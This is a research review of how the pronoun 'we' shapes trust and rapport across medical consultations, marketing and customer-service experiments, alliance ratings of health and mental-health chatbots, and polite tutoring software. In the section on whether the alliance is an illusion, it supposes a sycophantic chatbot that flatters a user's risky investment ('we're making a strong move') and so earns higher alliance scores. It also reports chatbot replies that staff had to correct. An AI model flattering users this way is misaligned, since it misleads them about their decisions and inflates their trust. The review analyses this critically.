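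### Doctors' "we"

A consultation with a doctor is in some ways closer to a conversation with an assistant than therapy or marriage is. It is often short, one side has specialized knowledge, and the other has to live with the decision. *"I" and "We"* (Skelton, Wearn and Hobbs, 2002) analyzed 373 consultations with 40 family doctors in Britain. "We" made up 23.5% of doctors' personal pronouns but only 2.9% of patients'. Doctors used it in three senses: inclusive (the doctor and the patient), exclusive (the doctors or the practice without the patient) and human (human beings in general).

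Doctors usually followed "I" with a verb of thinking, and "we" with a verb of physical action or an auxiliary such as "will". Skelton and colleagues summarize the typical consultation as a patient who says "I suffer" and a doctor who says "I think" and then "We will act". The patient is included in the treatment but not in the reasoning behind it. The researchers conclude that the wording could seem encouraging to anyone who values partnership, but that power in the consultation may still be unequal.

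They did not report how patients reacted, but patients' own choice of pronoun provides some evidence. *The Doctor Helped Me Decide* examined how women described consultations about contraception. Only about half used "we" for something they and the doctor did together, as in "we came up with a plan together". Some women who said they had shared the decision never used "we" this way. Researchers could study assistants similarly by asking users to describe a finished task and noting who says "we decided" and who says "I decided".

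*Tailoring the delivery of cancer diagnosis to adolescent and young adult patients* found that when oncologists explained test results and treatment plans, they used "we" to mean the medical team, not the patient. This may reassure patients that the doctor isn't deciding alone, but it may also distance the doctor from personal responsibility. An AI assistant that says "we recommend keeping three months' rent in reserve" could have both effects, even though there may be no team behind it.

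In other cases it is hard to say what the doctor and patient share. In *The language we borrow*, Sai (2026), a medical student, recalls a consultant telling a patient that his cancer had progressed despite chemotherapy, then saying "We'll keep fighting". The people in the room seemed to calm down, although the prognosis had not changed. Sai found the phrase reassuring and had not yet asked "what, exactly, was being shared". A patient could also hear it as a medical judgment that further treatment is worthwhile, which the consultant may not have meant to give. This single recollection illustrates how "we" could create perceived endorsement, but it can't show how often that happens.

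Many clinicians choose "we" and "let's" deliberately. In *Communicating Bad News*, clinicians told interviewers that they use language of partnership to build trust. One described saying "Let's look at it together" to a patient who had brought in a report. Staff in *The Rapid interaction*, a study of starting HIV treatment quickly, likewise described saying "we" instead of "you" as a subtle way to express partnership. These are accounts of what professionals hope the wording will do, and they are not evidence that patients trusted them more.

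### Cause and effect

If clinicians save "we" for frightened patients and bad news, they will say it most in conversations that are already difficult. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. For example, people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, but the pills aren't the cause. The negative correlation in Ryu and colleagues' study could have arisen this way, and a study that measured only one session per patient can't rule this out.

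The positive correlations among couples have a similar weakness, since happy couples may say "we" more. The studies in which "we" predicted later health are stronger evidence, because the words came before the outcome, but a good relationship could still have produced both. Rentscher also describes work with 56 couples in which therapists used techniques meant to get partners to face a health problem together. Both partners then said "we" more within the same session, so their use of the word was at least partly a result of what the therapist did.

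Changing the pronoun to "we" may also cause a relationship to seem closer and better. Hinnekens and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Fitzsimons and Kay as evidence of this effect. It is weaker evidence that "we" makes people trust a speaker, and weaker still that it makes them believe what the speaker says about a restaurant's finances.

Transcripts also can't show how a conversation felt. *Shared Decision Making and the Experience of Partnership in Primary Care* (2006) compared what observers saw in 18 patients' visits with what the patients and doctors said when they watched the recordings. The shared decision-making that observers saw often didn't coincide with a feeling of partnership. So even a careful count of inclusive "we" is a poor substitute for asking patients how the visit felt.

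These studies give reason to doubt the simple rule that more "we" means a stronger alliance, and they record how many things professionals mean by the word. None of them tested perceived endorsement (whether patients thought the professional approved of a particular choice) or calibration (whether patients' trust matched how often the professional was right). To isolate the effect of "we", researchers would need minimal pairs, which are replies that differ only in whether they use the word. These are hard to get from a therapist in the middle of a session, but software can produce both versions of a reply.

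## Experiments on "we" in advertising and customer service

Marketing researchers have tested the effect of "we" by comparing company messages that differ in little besides that word. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because "we" covered different people in different experiments. In one set of experiments, an inclusive "we", which covered both the bank and the customer, improved customers' opinion of their bank. In another, customers were more satisfied with employees who said "I" than with those who said "we", which almost always excluded the customer.

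### Banks, insurers and their customers

Sela, Wheeler and Sarial-Abi (2012), in *We Are Not the Same as You and I*, ran four experiments that compared "we" with "you and [the brand]" in marketing texts. Krakovsky (2012), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes one about the bank Wells Fargo. Participants read a passage presented as part of an ad, then rated their attitude towards the bank and how likely they were to recommend it. One version included the sentence "Together, we make whatever decisions necessary to ensure your life goes uninterrupted". Another replaced "we" with "you and Wells Fargo". A third mentioned only Wells Fargo.

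Wells Fargo's customers gave the best ratings after reading "we", but the wording made no difference to non-customers. The researchers found the same pattern with the Stanford Federal Credit Union. Krakovsky doesn't report how much better "we" did, so the effect could be too small to matter in practice.

The researchers concluded that non-customers hadn't cared enough about the bank to notice the pronoun. In another experiment, they got participants to think harder about the message by telling them they belonged to a small group whose opinions mattered. Non-customers then preferred "you and [the brand]" to "we". A press release, *Why do consumers dislike corporate brands that get too familiar?* (2012), reports that non-customers preferred the more distant wording but doesn't mention careful reading. The paper's abstract lists depth of thought as one of the conditions for the effect, so Krakovsky's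 account is probably the better guide to how people react to an ad they only glance at.

Even customers don't always welcome "we". The researchers found that people tend to feel closer to their bank than to their health insurer, then compared Wells Fargo with the insurer Aetna. Wells Fargo's customers again preferred "we", but Aetna's customers preferred "you and Aetna". According to Krakovsky, people see health insurers as adversaries and don't expect one to act like a friend. So "we" seems to help when it matches the closeness readers already expect, and to arouse suspicion when it implies a closer relationship than that.

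FoodNavigator-USA's *Relating to customers* (2012) adds that the pattern held for hypothetical brands as well as real ones. That makes the explanation more convincing, because people choose their bank, and Wells Fargo customers may differ from other readers in ways unrelated to closeness.

This marketing result bears most directly on trust. Sela and colleagues found that the wording changed how trustworthy the brand seemed, and that this statistically accounted for the change in attitude. The attitude may have changed first, though, since people who have just warmed to a bank may rate it as more trustworthy for that reason. Either way, changing the pronoun altered the ratings without changing how reliable the bank was. Wheeler, one of the researchers, told Krakovsky he would bet that readers couldn't recall which pronoun they had seen. If he is right, they could hardly have corrected for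 its effect.

"Together, you and Wells Fargo make whatever decisions necessary" also presents the customer and the bank as deciding together. So the comparison tested a more intimate way of expressing the partnership and can't show the effect of the partnership itself, a limit that matters for assistants. The version that mentioned only Wells Fargo comes closer to testing that effect, but it also changes who makes the decisions.

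The English "we" is also ambiguous. A reader could take "we make whatever decisions necessary" to mean that the company's staff decide for the customer. That would be alarming from a health insurer, for reasons that have little to do with excessive familiarity.

Jansen's view of "we" implies that replacing it with "you and I" should change very little. The swap did make little difference to non-customers who read casually, but it mattered to customers. However, a company that calls itself "Wells Fargo" also stops speaking in the first person, so part of the difference may come from the company naming itself. An assistant that wrote "you and ChatGPT can fix this" would sound odd for the same reason.

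These results need independent replication. All four experiments came from one team, and the effect reverses depending on the company, the reader's relationship with it, and how carefully the reader is thinking. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce many findings from that period about subtle cues. Western University's *Brands, give consumers some distance, says new research* offers some indirect support for matching language to how close readers feel to a brand. It describes work in which concrete language persuaded people who felt close to a brand, while abstract language had more effect on those who felt distant, but that work didn't test pronouns.

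### Employees who say "I"

People who work in customer service tend to think they should speak for the company. Packard, Moore and McFerran (2018), in *(I'm) Happy to Help (You)*, asked 67 service managers and 179 service employees to choose between two replies to a customer, one beginning "We are happy to help" and the other "I am happy to help". Of the managers, 91.8% chose "we", as did 88.3% of the employees.

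The researchers sent made-up customer emails to 40 large online retailers. Every reply contained "we", but only 45% contained "I". "We" and related words made up 4.83% of the replies' text, nearly five times their share of therapists' speech in Ryu and colleagues' study.

Independent judges found that the "we" in the retailers' replies was exclusive in 100% of cases, meaning "my colleagues and I" and not the customer. It was also exclusive in 98% of cases in a sample of 100 emails from another retailer, which supplied the study's sales data. Packard and colleagues' results therefore provide almost no evidence about inclusive "we" and don't show that "let's" harms trust.

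The sales data came from an online retailer of entertainment and information products, which provided 2,098 customer-service exchanges from 2004 and could link 1,277 of them to a purchase account. The researchers compared the pronouns in the employee's first reply with the customer's spending over the next 90 days. They adjusted for spending in the previous 90 days and for the customer's own pronouns.

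Customers spent more when the employee had said "I" more often (p < 0.001). A 10% increase in the use of "I" was associated with a 0.8% increase in spending. "We" had no detectable relationship with spending (p = 0.18). The association between "I" and spending was no longer significant when the researchers extended the period to a year.

These pronouns were not randomly assigned, so conscientious employees may both write "I" more and solve more problems. In that case, the pronoun would be a sign of good service rather than a cause of sales. The result held after an adjustment for how fully two judges thought the problem had been resolved, but the adjustment was rough because the judges' scores correlated at only 0.43.

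Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide who sees which version. All scores in the table are averages on seven-point scales, and "combined" means satisfaction and willingness to buy taken together. Participant numbers are for the whole experiment, including any versions the table leaves out.

| Situation | Participants | Measure | "I" | "We" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
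| Six retailers' real emails | 211 Canadian students | Satisfaction | 5.32 | 4.48 | – |
| Six retailers' real emails | The same students | Willingness to buy | 5.07 | 4.40 | – |
| Late order | 159 Americans | Combined | 5.19 | 4.01 | 4.38 |
| Shopping for jeans | 159 Canadian students | Combined | 6.04 | 5.57 | – |
| Shopping for jeans, second experiment | 413 Americans | Combined | 5.98 | 5.40 | – |
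| Late order, second experiment | 326 Americans | Satisfaction | 5.17 | – | 4.28 |
| Late order, second experiment | The same Americans | Willingness to buy | 4.76 | – | 4.08 |

In the real emails, the researchers replaced "we" with "I" only where the meaning stayed the same, in 31 of 36 cases. They kept "we" in "we do not offer international shipping" because the policy belongs to the company. "I" did better than "we" for all six retailers, although the difference in willingness to buy was not significant for two of them.

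The first late-order experiment is the most informative because it included a reply with neither pronoun. "I found that the order is leaving the warehouse" scored higher than both "We found that the order is leaving the warehouse" and "The order is leaving the warehouse". The "we" reply scored 0.37 points below the one without a pronoun, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). The advantage of "I" over "we" therefore came from a benefit of "I", with no clear penalty even for exclusive "we". However, only about 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small penalty.

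Packard and colleagues attribute the advantage of "I" to two impressions. Participants rated an employee who wrote "I" as more empathetic and as making more effort on their behalf (agency), and both ratings helped explain the higher satisfaction statistically. The researchers draw on Goffman's idea that wording assigns roles to the people in a conversation. "I will take care of that" gives the job to a particular person, while "we will take care of that" leaves it with an unspecified group.

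The pronoun mattered much less when customers had better evidence about the salesperson. In the first jeans experiment, some participants also read that she always seemed to understand them and went out of her way to help. Among these participants, the score was 5.96 for "I" and 6.09 for "we", not a significant difference. The second jeans experiment produced the same result whether the extra information concerned her understanding, her effort or both. This suggests that an assistant's pronouns would influence new users more than people who have already seen how well it works.

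Customers don't seem to know they react this way. Packard and colleagues asked 498 people what a company's employees should talk about. Those who had never worked as managers or in customer service rated talking about how "we" can address the problem at 5.84 out of 7, and how "I" can at 5.10. Their answers may partly reflect whose job they think it is to solve the problem, but they are the opposite of what the experiments found. So people who say they would like a chatbot to use "we", as participants in *Chatbots language design* did, may not respond better when it does.

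### When "you" replaces "we"

A writer who removes "we" often has to put "you" in its place, which can make customers less satisfied and less willing to buy. Packard and colleagues asked 451 people to imagine returning a faulty product. In one reply, the employee wrote "If you have your username, you can look into the account". That reply averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and willingness to buy, against 4.70 for a version without "you" or "your" (p = 0.08). A reply that mentioned "your account" without telling the customer to look into it averaged 4.88, significantly higher than 4.41.

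A second experiment, about alterations to a work outfit, found a larger drop. Sentences such as "you'll pick it up when it's ready" averaged 4.69, compared with 5.35 for the version without "you". Participants also rated the employee who said "you" as less empathetic and less active on their behalf. In the product-return experiment, participants may have resented the chore more than the pronoun, since the employee had just told them to look into their own account. That explanation is weaker here because the customer has to collect the outfit in every version.

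"You can check the figures" may seem to hand the work back to the user, so it is not a neutral substitute for "let's check the figures". An experiment that compared only those two sentences could find that users prefer "let's" without showing that inclusive "we" does any good. It would also need a version with neither word, such as "The next step is to check the figures".

In criticism, "you" can do more damage than "we". Stanford Graduate School of Business describes experiments in which Hussein and Tormala showed people hostile or critical messages worded with either "you" or "we". One message was a team member's feedback to another on a failed project. The researchers found that "you" was harmful in such messages, although earlier work had found that it could make a writer seem more receptive in neutral or positive ones. Their finding fits the politeness theorists' prediction that "we've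 left out the rent" should offend less than "you've left out the rent".

### What could carry over to an assistant

The effect of expected closeness seems the most likely to carry over to AI assistants, because it depends on readers' expectations and doesn't require a human speaker. Someone who discusses a drinking problem with an assistant every evening may welcome "we'll get through this week". But a customer disputing a bill with an assistant on a health insurer's website may find "let's sort this out together" as unwelcome as Aetna's customers found "we". The same assistant could get either reaction, depending on which company uses it and for what.

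If the pattern does carry over to AI assistants, Sela and colleagues' results suggest that "we" would raise trust among people who feel close to the assistant and lower it among careful readers who don't. This could make calibration worse where the first group already trusts the assistant too much and the second too little. But people who feel close to an assistant don't necessarily trust it too much, because some regular users will have learned from experience that it is reliable.

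The advantage of "I" depends more on there being a human employee. When an employee says "I'll take care of that", customers can reasonably infer that a particular person has accepted responsibility and may care about them. Users who doubt that software can care may not infer this from an assistant's "I", and users who do may be crediting the assistant with feelings it lacks. "I" could still be useful if the assistant can act, since users learn from "I'll update the order" that the assistant will make the change. Experiments in which chatbots call themselves either "I" or "the system" test the effect of an assistant's "I" more directly.

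Exclusive "we" needs a company to refer to. An insurer's assistant can accurately write "we don't cover this treatment", but "we looked into your claim" is misleading if only the software looked, because it suggests staff were involved. A customer might then see no need to ask for a human review.

Packard and colleagues' advice to replace "we" with "I" doesn't automatically apply to inclusive "we". In the emails they studied, someone at the company did the work whether the employee wrote "I" or "we". But an assistant that changes "let's draft it" to "I'll draft it" takes the user out of the task. The researchers suggest that "we" might help when it covers both the employee and the customer, but they leave this to future research.

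None of these experiments measured perceived endorsement. A customer asking about a late parcel hasn't made a questionable decision that the company could approve of. The Wells Fargo ad comes closest, because it says that the bank and the customer make decisions together, but it doesn't mention a particular decision. A reader could like the bank more after seeing that sentence without believing that the bank would approve of putting their savings into a restaurant.

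## Ratings of the alliance between people and software

People who use health software for weeks can rate their relationship with it on the same questionnaire that patients use to rate therapists. Users of mental health chatbots often give scores similar to those patients give therapists. But the ratings cover the whole program, so they provide little evidence about the effect of "we", and a high score doesn't show that a chatbot deserves its users' trust.

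### An exercise coach designed to build an alliance

Bickmore and Picard (2005), in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, tested an early attempt to build a working alliance into software. In their program, an animated coach called Laura encouraged people to exercise. Laura spoke aloud, and users picked most of their replies from menus. In late 2002, 101 people, most of them MIT students, started a 30-day trial in one of three randomly assigned groups. One group recorded their exercise and read educational pages but never saw Laura. The other two groups also talked with Laura for a few minutes a day about their goals and progress, and in one of these groups Laura tried to build a relationship with the users.

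This relational version differed from the plain one in eight behaviors. It made small talk, joked, responded to users' moods with empathy, and asked users how they and the software were getting along. It addressed users as a friend would and used the politeness of people who know each other well. Its greetings and farewells linked one day's conversation to the next, and its body language was warmer, with more gestures and eye contact.

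Inclusive pronouns are not among the eight, but a second report on the same trial, *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions* (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005), mentions them as part of the wording that Laura used to signal a close relationship. *Relational Agents* (Bickmore, 2003), the doctoral thesis behind the project, had suggested that inclusive pronouns might strengthen the bond and that the coach could use them from the first conversation. In one printed conversation, Laura asks, "So, when can we get together again?" This inclusive "we" refers to a shared activity and is close to the one in "let's draft it". The two versions probably differed in how often they used "we", but the size of the difference is unknown.

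Users of the relational version liked Laura more and were keener to continue, but they didn't exercise more.

| Measure | Plain version | Relational version |
|---|---|---|
| WAI bond, day 27 (1–7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| WAI tasks, day 27 (1–7) | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| WAI goals, day 27 (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Liking for Laura (1–7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue with Laura (1–4) | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose "I'll miss you" as a farewell | 35% | 69% |
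| Days in the last week with over 30 minutes of activity | 6.25 | 6.22 |

The differences in the bond, liking, wish to continue and farewells were statistically significant, but the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. The overall WAI score did not differ significantly. The evidence about the bond may also be weaker than it looks, because the paper gives a t statistic of 2.26 for day 27, but the printed averages and standard deviations imply one of about 1.2, which would not be significant.

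Bickmore and colleagues found that by day 27, users of the relational version agreed more strongly with statements that Laura liked them, was concerned about their welfare, and shared a mutual respect with them. But they were not significantly more confident in Laura's ability to help them (p = 0.16). The friendlier behavior may therefore have convinced users that Laura meant well, but not that it was more competent.

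The trial also found no evidence that the relational version increased perceived endorsement. The two groups' scores for agreement on goals were identical at day 27, though with about 60 people in the two groups combined, the trial could have missed a small effect. Users of the relational version did agree more that Laura cared about them even when they did things it didn't approve of, so the bond they reported didn't depend on endorsement.

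Even a clear difference in the bond would not isolate the effect of "we", because the relational version changed at least eight things at once. Empathy or small talk could have produced all of it. "We" might have helped, made no difference, or mildly annoyed people while the other behaviors made up for it. Bickmore and Picard acknowledge that some of the behaviors may have been ineffective. Testing every combination of eight behaviors would take 256 versions of Laura. A simpler experiment would keep everything else the same and replace "When can we get together again?" with "When is the next session?"

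### How users rate mental health chatbots

Most later researchers asked people to rate a finished chatbot, usually with the twelve-statement form of the WAI, scored from 1 to 5. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) analyzes ratings of Woebot from the largest survey. Woebot taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) and belonged to an older generation of chatbots that follow rules and scripts. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (2022) reports a similar survey of another CBT chatbot.

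More recent studies cover chatbots built on generative AI. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Dartmouth's Therabot on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed users of Ash, a commercial app. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) followed users of Clare, which people can text or phone. Its data come from 2023 and 2024, so the model behind Clare was already old when the paper came out.

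| Chatbot | Who rated it | Average WAI score (1–5) | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 of 177,212 eligible users | 3.36 | None |
| Wysa | 1,205 users | 3.64 | None |
| Therabot | Users in a trial of 210 adults | 3.59 | Waiting list |
| Ash | Users in a sample of 305, from 1,808 records | 3.96 | None |
| Clare | New users, after 3–5 days | 3.76 | None |

None of these studies varied the chatbot's pronouns. Hull and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not analyze what Ash and its users wrote. Ash's higher score could therefore reflect its wording, its usefulness, or the kind of people who stayed long enough to rate it.

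The claim that chatbots match therapists comes from comparing averages across separate studies. Darcy and colleagues compared Woebot's score for the bond alone, 3.84, with 4.0 for individual therapy and 3.8 for group therapy, but ran no statistical test. The therapy patients gave their ratings after two to eight weeks, and Woebot's users gave theirs within five days. People may also rate a free-standing app highly because it exceeds their expectations, which may be lower than for a therapist. Therabot's users were compared with untreated people on a waiting list, who had no therapist to rate. In The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), one of the Therabot researchers hoped that future trials would include a direct comparison with human therapists.

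Sources can describe the same number differently. The summary of Heinz and colleagues' trial calls their result similar to that of ordinary outpatient therapy, whereas the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) describes it as moderate.

People who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it before rating it, which probably raises the average ratings. Only about 20% of Woebot's eligible users answered the questionnaires. If the rest had averaged 2.5, the overall average would have been about 2.7 instead of 3.36. Wysa's average rose from 3.64 to 3.75 in three days, but only 226 of the 1,205 users answered the second time. The Ash study excluded people who hadn't completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, though it also excluded others for medical reasons or because their symptoms were too mild.

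Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the result. The Woebot survey's five authors all worked for Woebot's maker, and they did not share their data. Two of the Ash study's four authors worked for Ash's maker. Dartmouth developed Therabot and funded its trial. The Clare study was more independent, since a team at the Charité hospital in Berlin managed the data and the company had no access to the research dataset. These ties don't make the scores wrong, but the researchers chose which results from other studies to compare their scores with, and that choice affects whether a chatbot seems to match a therapist.

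The questionnaire may also encourage the impression it measures. One statement reads, "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct", which contains an inclusive "we" even if the chatbot never used one. Woebot also asked the questions itself during the chat, so some users may have given higher ratings than they would have on a separate form.

### Whether the alliance is an illusion

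Four of the twelve statements concern the bond, and all four presuppose that the other party has an attitude towards the client. In Darcy and colleagues' survey, users gave an average of 3.89 to the statement that Woebot liked them and 4.20 to the statement that they and Woebot respected each other. They gave an average of 2.53 to the statement that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change. Users thus agreed more strongly that a scripted program respected them than that it had helped them see how they might change, although five days is little time for therapy to help.

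Critics conclude that such scores measure an illusion. *A bridge, not a destination* (2026), a study of how YouTube viewers see AI mental health support, describes the objection that users may be projecting human qualities onto a system that cannot return them. People can fill in the questionnaire without having much of a relationship to rate. In *Motive-Oriented, Personalized, Internet-Based Interventions for Depression* (2022), participants filled it in about a contact person the online program mentioned but they never interacted with.

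A patient who reports that a human therapist likes them is also guessing, as defenders could point out. But the therapist can fill in a version of the same questionnaire, so researchers can compare the two accounts. For a chatbot, they have only the user's account.

A high bond score doesn't prove that users hold false beliefs. Woebot presented itself openly as a robot, and Laura joked about not having a mouth. Bickmore and Picard added "at least in the best way she can" to a statement about mutual understanding, so that people who knew computers don't really understand them could answer honestly. One participant didn't know whether Laura had feelings or cared, but said "it worked for me and I'm happy". Someone like that might agree that Laura liked them without meaning it literally. To find out how many users do mean it literally, researchers would have to ask more direct questions, such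 as whether the chatbot would worry if the user stopped writing.

The statements about goals and tasks don't presuppose feelings, but *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot* (2024) describes them as less relevant to its chatbot, Fido, because users decided on the goals and tasks as they went along. Users of most general-purpose assistants do the same, so a high score for agreeing on goals might mean only that the assistant did as the user asked.

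A high alliance score could reflect a failure to disagree. According to *From Alliance to Nexus* (2026), therapists sometimes have to challenge a client, which can temporarily damage the alliance. A sycophantic chatbot could avoid that damage by never objecting. If a user planned to invest in a restaurant, an assistant that said "we're making a strong move" might score higher than one that questioned the investment, though its score might drop if the restaurant failed.

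### Whether the alliance predicts engagement or benefit

Defenders also argue that, regardless of what the chatbot feels, the score measures something useful if people who report a stronger alliance use the chatbot more and recover better.

The evidence on whether a strong alliance keeps people engaged is mixed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026), a survey, found that people who reported a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, but not for longer at a time. Frequent use could have strengthened the alliance, rather than the reverse. Clare's users reported a high average alliance within days, yet most did not stay in the study. Of 348 active users, only 53 qualified for the four-week sample and 21 for the eight-week sample, which required both continued use and completed questionnaires. Some of the others may have kept using Clare without completing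 the questionnaires.

Among the 53, the average alliance score rose by 0.20, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42. Schäfer and colleagues warn that the group was small and highly selected. Looking only at the people who stayed would show a stable or growing alliance but leave out the 295 who didn't meet the criteria.

Alliance ratings are more consistently linked with benefit. Hull and colleagues found that Ash users' alliance scores in week 2 accounted for about 9% of the variation in how much their depression had improved by week 6, and 11% for anxiety. This is close to the 8% that Flückiger and colleagues found in therapy with humans. However, the users who recovered fastest had already fallen below the usual thresholds for depression and anxiety by week 2, when they gave their ratings, so they may have liked Ash because they felt better.

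Ash users who didn't improve also gave fairly high scores. They made up 48% of the sample, and their average in week 2 was 42.4 out of 60. That is about 3.5 per statement, just above the 3.45 that Schäfer and colleagues treat as high. So a user can report a good alliance with a chatbot that isn't helping them.

A larger study has a similar limitation. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to a chatbot, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell about two points more with the chatbot than with group therapy. Students who reported a stronger alliance with the chatbot also used it more and improved more. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the chatbot reduced anxiety, but not that a stronger alliance did, because the researchers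 did not assign students to a strong or weak alliance. Students who were already recovering or more motivated could have scored higher on alliance, use and improvement.

The exercise trial is a better test of whether a stronger alliance benefits users, because the researchers tried to strengthen it. Users became more eager to continue, but they did not exercise more. This is only weak evidence against a benefit, since the difference in the bond was small and many participants were already active at the start. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a better bond may not be enough without more agreement on goals and tasks.

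Critics and defenders could both be right. People may misunderstand what a chatbot feels and still be comforted enough to keep doing the exercises it recommends. The score would then be useful for predicting engagement, even though the user's belief would be mistaken and the advice might be unreliable.

### Trust and the quality of advice

None of these studies compared users' trust in a chatbot with the quality of its advice, so they can't show whether an alliance makes that trust better or worse calibrated. The original form, which Bickmore and Picard used, included statements about mutual trust and confidence in the helper's ability. The twelve-statement short form has no statements about trust, and its bond statements are about being liked, respected, appreciated and cared for.

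Reports of the results can blur this difference. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants could trust Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. During the trial, staff had to correct inappropriate replies 13 times, including some that gave medical advice. That may be a low rate, since the average user sent 260 messages. But participants' trust would be well calibrated only if they doubted those replies more than the others, which an average alliance score can't show.

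Hull and colleagues tested the quality of Ash's replies by giving the model ten test messages about problems such as delusions and suicidal thoughts and generating 100 replies to each. An AI judge rated 87.7% of the replies appropriate, and Ash's safety filters would have blocked the rest. The researchers generated these replies outside users' conversations, so the replies could not have affected users' alliance scores.

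Undeserved trust may matter less for some decisions than for others. Bickmore and Picard cite a theory that people are influenced by how likable and trustworthy a source seems when a decision matters little to them, but hardly at all when it matters a great deal. If this is true of assistants, a friendly "we" would affect how a user opens an email more than whether they invest in a restaurant. The theory is less reassuring about a user who has no other way to judge the restaurant's finances and relies on how the assistant seems.

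Researchers could test this with data like the Therabot trial's. They could check whether users with high alliance scores were more likely to act on the inappropriate replies that staff later corrected. They would also need to check how often the same users followed good advice, since a strong alliance could make people more willing to accept both good and bad advice.

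## Experiments on the wording of tutors and chatbots

Researchers began testing polite wording in tutoring software in the early 2000s and have since run similar experiments on chatbots. Polite tutors sometimes help students learn more, and chattier chatbots can make false information more believable. But most of these experiments changed several features of the wording at once, and some didn't vary "we" at all, so they give only indirect evidence about the word's effect.

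### Polite tutoring software

Politeness theory predicts that students will respond better to instructions and corrections if the tutor softens them. Wang, Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2004 in *The Politeness Effect*, with students learning to use a factory simulator. A person behind the scenes chose what help to give, and software worded the message and read it aloud. The direct version of one hint was "Save the factory now". The polite version could be "Do you want to save the factory now?", "I would save the factory now" or "How about if we save our factory now?"

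Only the last of these contains an inclusive "we". The software varied its politeness at random, and the paper doesn't report how often students heard each form. Any benefit could therefore have come from the questions, which leave students free to say no, rather than from the suggestion of working together.

Students with the polite tutor averaged 19.5 on a test of what they had learned, compared with 15.6 for students with the direct tutor (p = 0.04). The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.2 to 7.4 points.

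Fifty-one students took part, five of them in a pilot, but the main comparison covers only 37. The researchers excluded, among others, students who could do the task without help. This probably made the effect look larger, because students who don't need a tutor have little reason to be affected by its wording.

The subgroup results fit that explanation. Politeness made a clear difference for students with no engineering background (18.8 against 14.1), but not for engineering students, who presumably found the program easier. The largest gap was among the 13 students who said they preferred indirect help (20.4 against 13.0). The researchers found no difference among those who preferred direct help. They compared many small groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

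Wang and Johnson, in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, ran a similar experiment with Tactical Iraqi, a program that teaches military personnel to speak Iraqi Arabic. Johnson worked for the company that makes it. Volunteers from Los Angeles used the program for an hour on each of two days and received either polite or direct written feedback. The analysis covers 50 people, 25 for each kind of feedback.

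| Measure | Polite tutor | Direct tutor | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quiz questions | 7.08 | 6.56 | 0.63 |
| Questions with a spoken answer | 5.08 | 3.64 | 0.04 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.92 | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| Matching questions | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Gain in confidence about learning Arabic | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.045 |

Politeness didn't improve the overall score. It was associated with scores about 0.6 standard deviations higher on spoken answers, which Wang and Johnson note were the hardest questions. But they tested three types of question separately, and the result for spoken answers would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also took quizzes only on the lessons they had completed, so a higher score could partly reflect completing more lessons.

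In one of the paper's matched pairs, the direct tutor tells a learner "No", explains what the phrase means and adds "Try again". The polite tutor begins "It's usually hard to get answers to this question right", gives the same explanation and ends "How about we try it again?" A learner who did better with the polite version could have been responding to the reassurance, the missing "No", the closing question or the "we".

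Wang and Johnson list eight kinds of polite wording with an example of each. Two examples use an inclusive "we" or "let's", including "Let's practice this a little bit more before we move on". Both suggest what to do next, and the software had four kinds of polite wording for such suggestions. If it used all four equally often and followed the examples, about half of its polite suggestions would have contained "we" or "let's". Learners may therefore have seen these words often, but always along with other softening.

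These tutors use "we" to include both the software and the learner, but the learner does nearly all the work. When the software suggests that "we try it again", only the learner speaks Arabic. This "we" resembles the nurse's "our pill", although none of these studies reports that learners found it patronizing. When an assistant says "let's draft it", however, the assistant writes most of the draft. The tutor's "let's" may encourage a student to make an effort, but a user could take the assistant's "let's" as permission to stop trying.

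### When politeness didn't help

*Polite web-based intelligent tutors* (McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2011) comes closest to testing "let's". It compared polite hints such as "Let's convert the units of the first item" with direct ones such as "Convert the units of the first item now". Besides "let's", these two hints differ only in the "now", which makes the command a little more abrupt. However, the tutors' feedback also differed in politeness, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of "let's".

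The researchers tested 132 high school students in their classrooms. Students with the polite tutor did no better than the others, immediately afterwards or on a later test. Politeness also didn't help students who started with little knowledge of the subject, although an earlier laboratory study had found that it did. One possible reason is that students in a classroom can also turn to a teacher and classmates for help, so the software's politeness matters less.

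McLaren and colleagues found that polite hints benefited the students who made the most errors while using the tutor. This is weaker evidence than a benefit for students with low scores beforehand, because the tutor's wording could itself have affected how many errors students made. If the polite hints helped some struggling students avoid errors, those students would drop out of the high-error group, while similar students who received direct hints would stay in it. The two high-error groups would then no longer be comparable.

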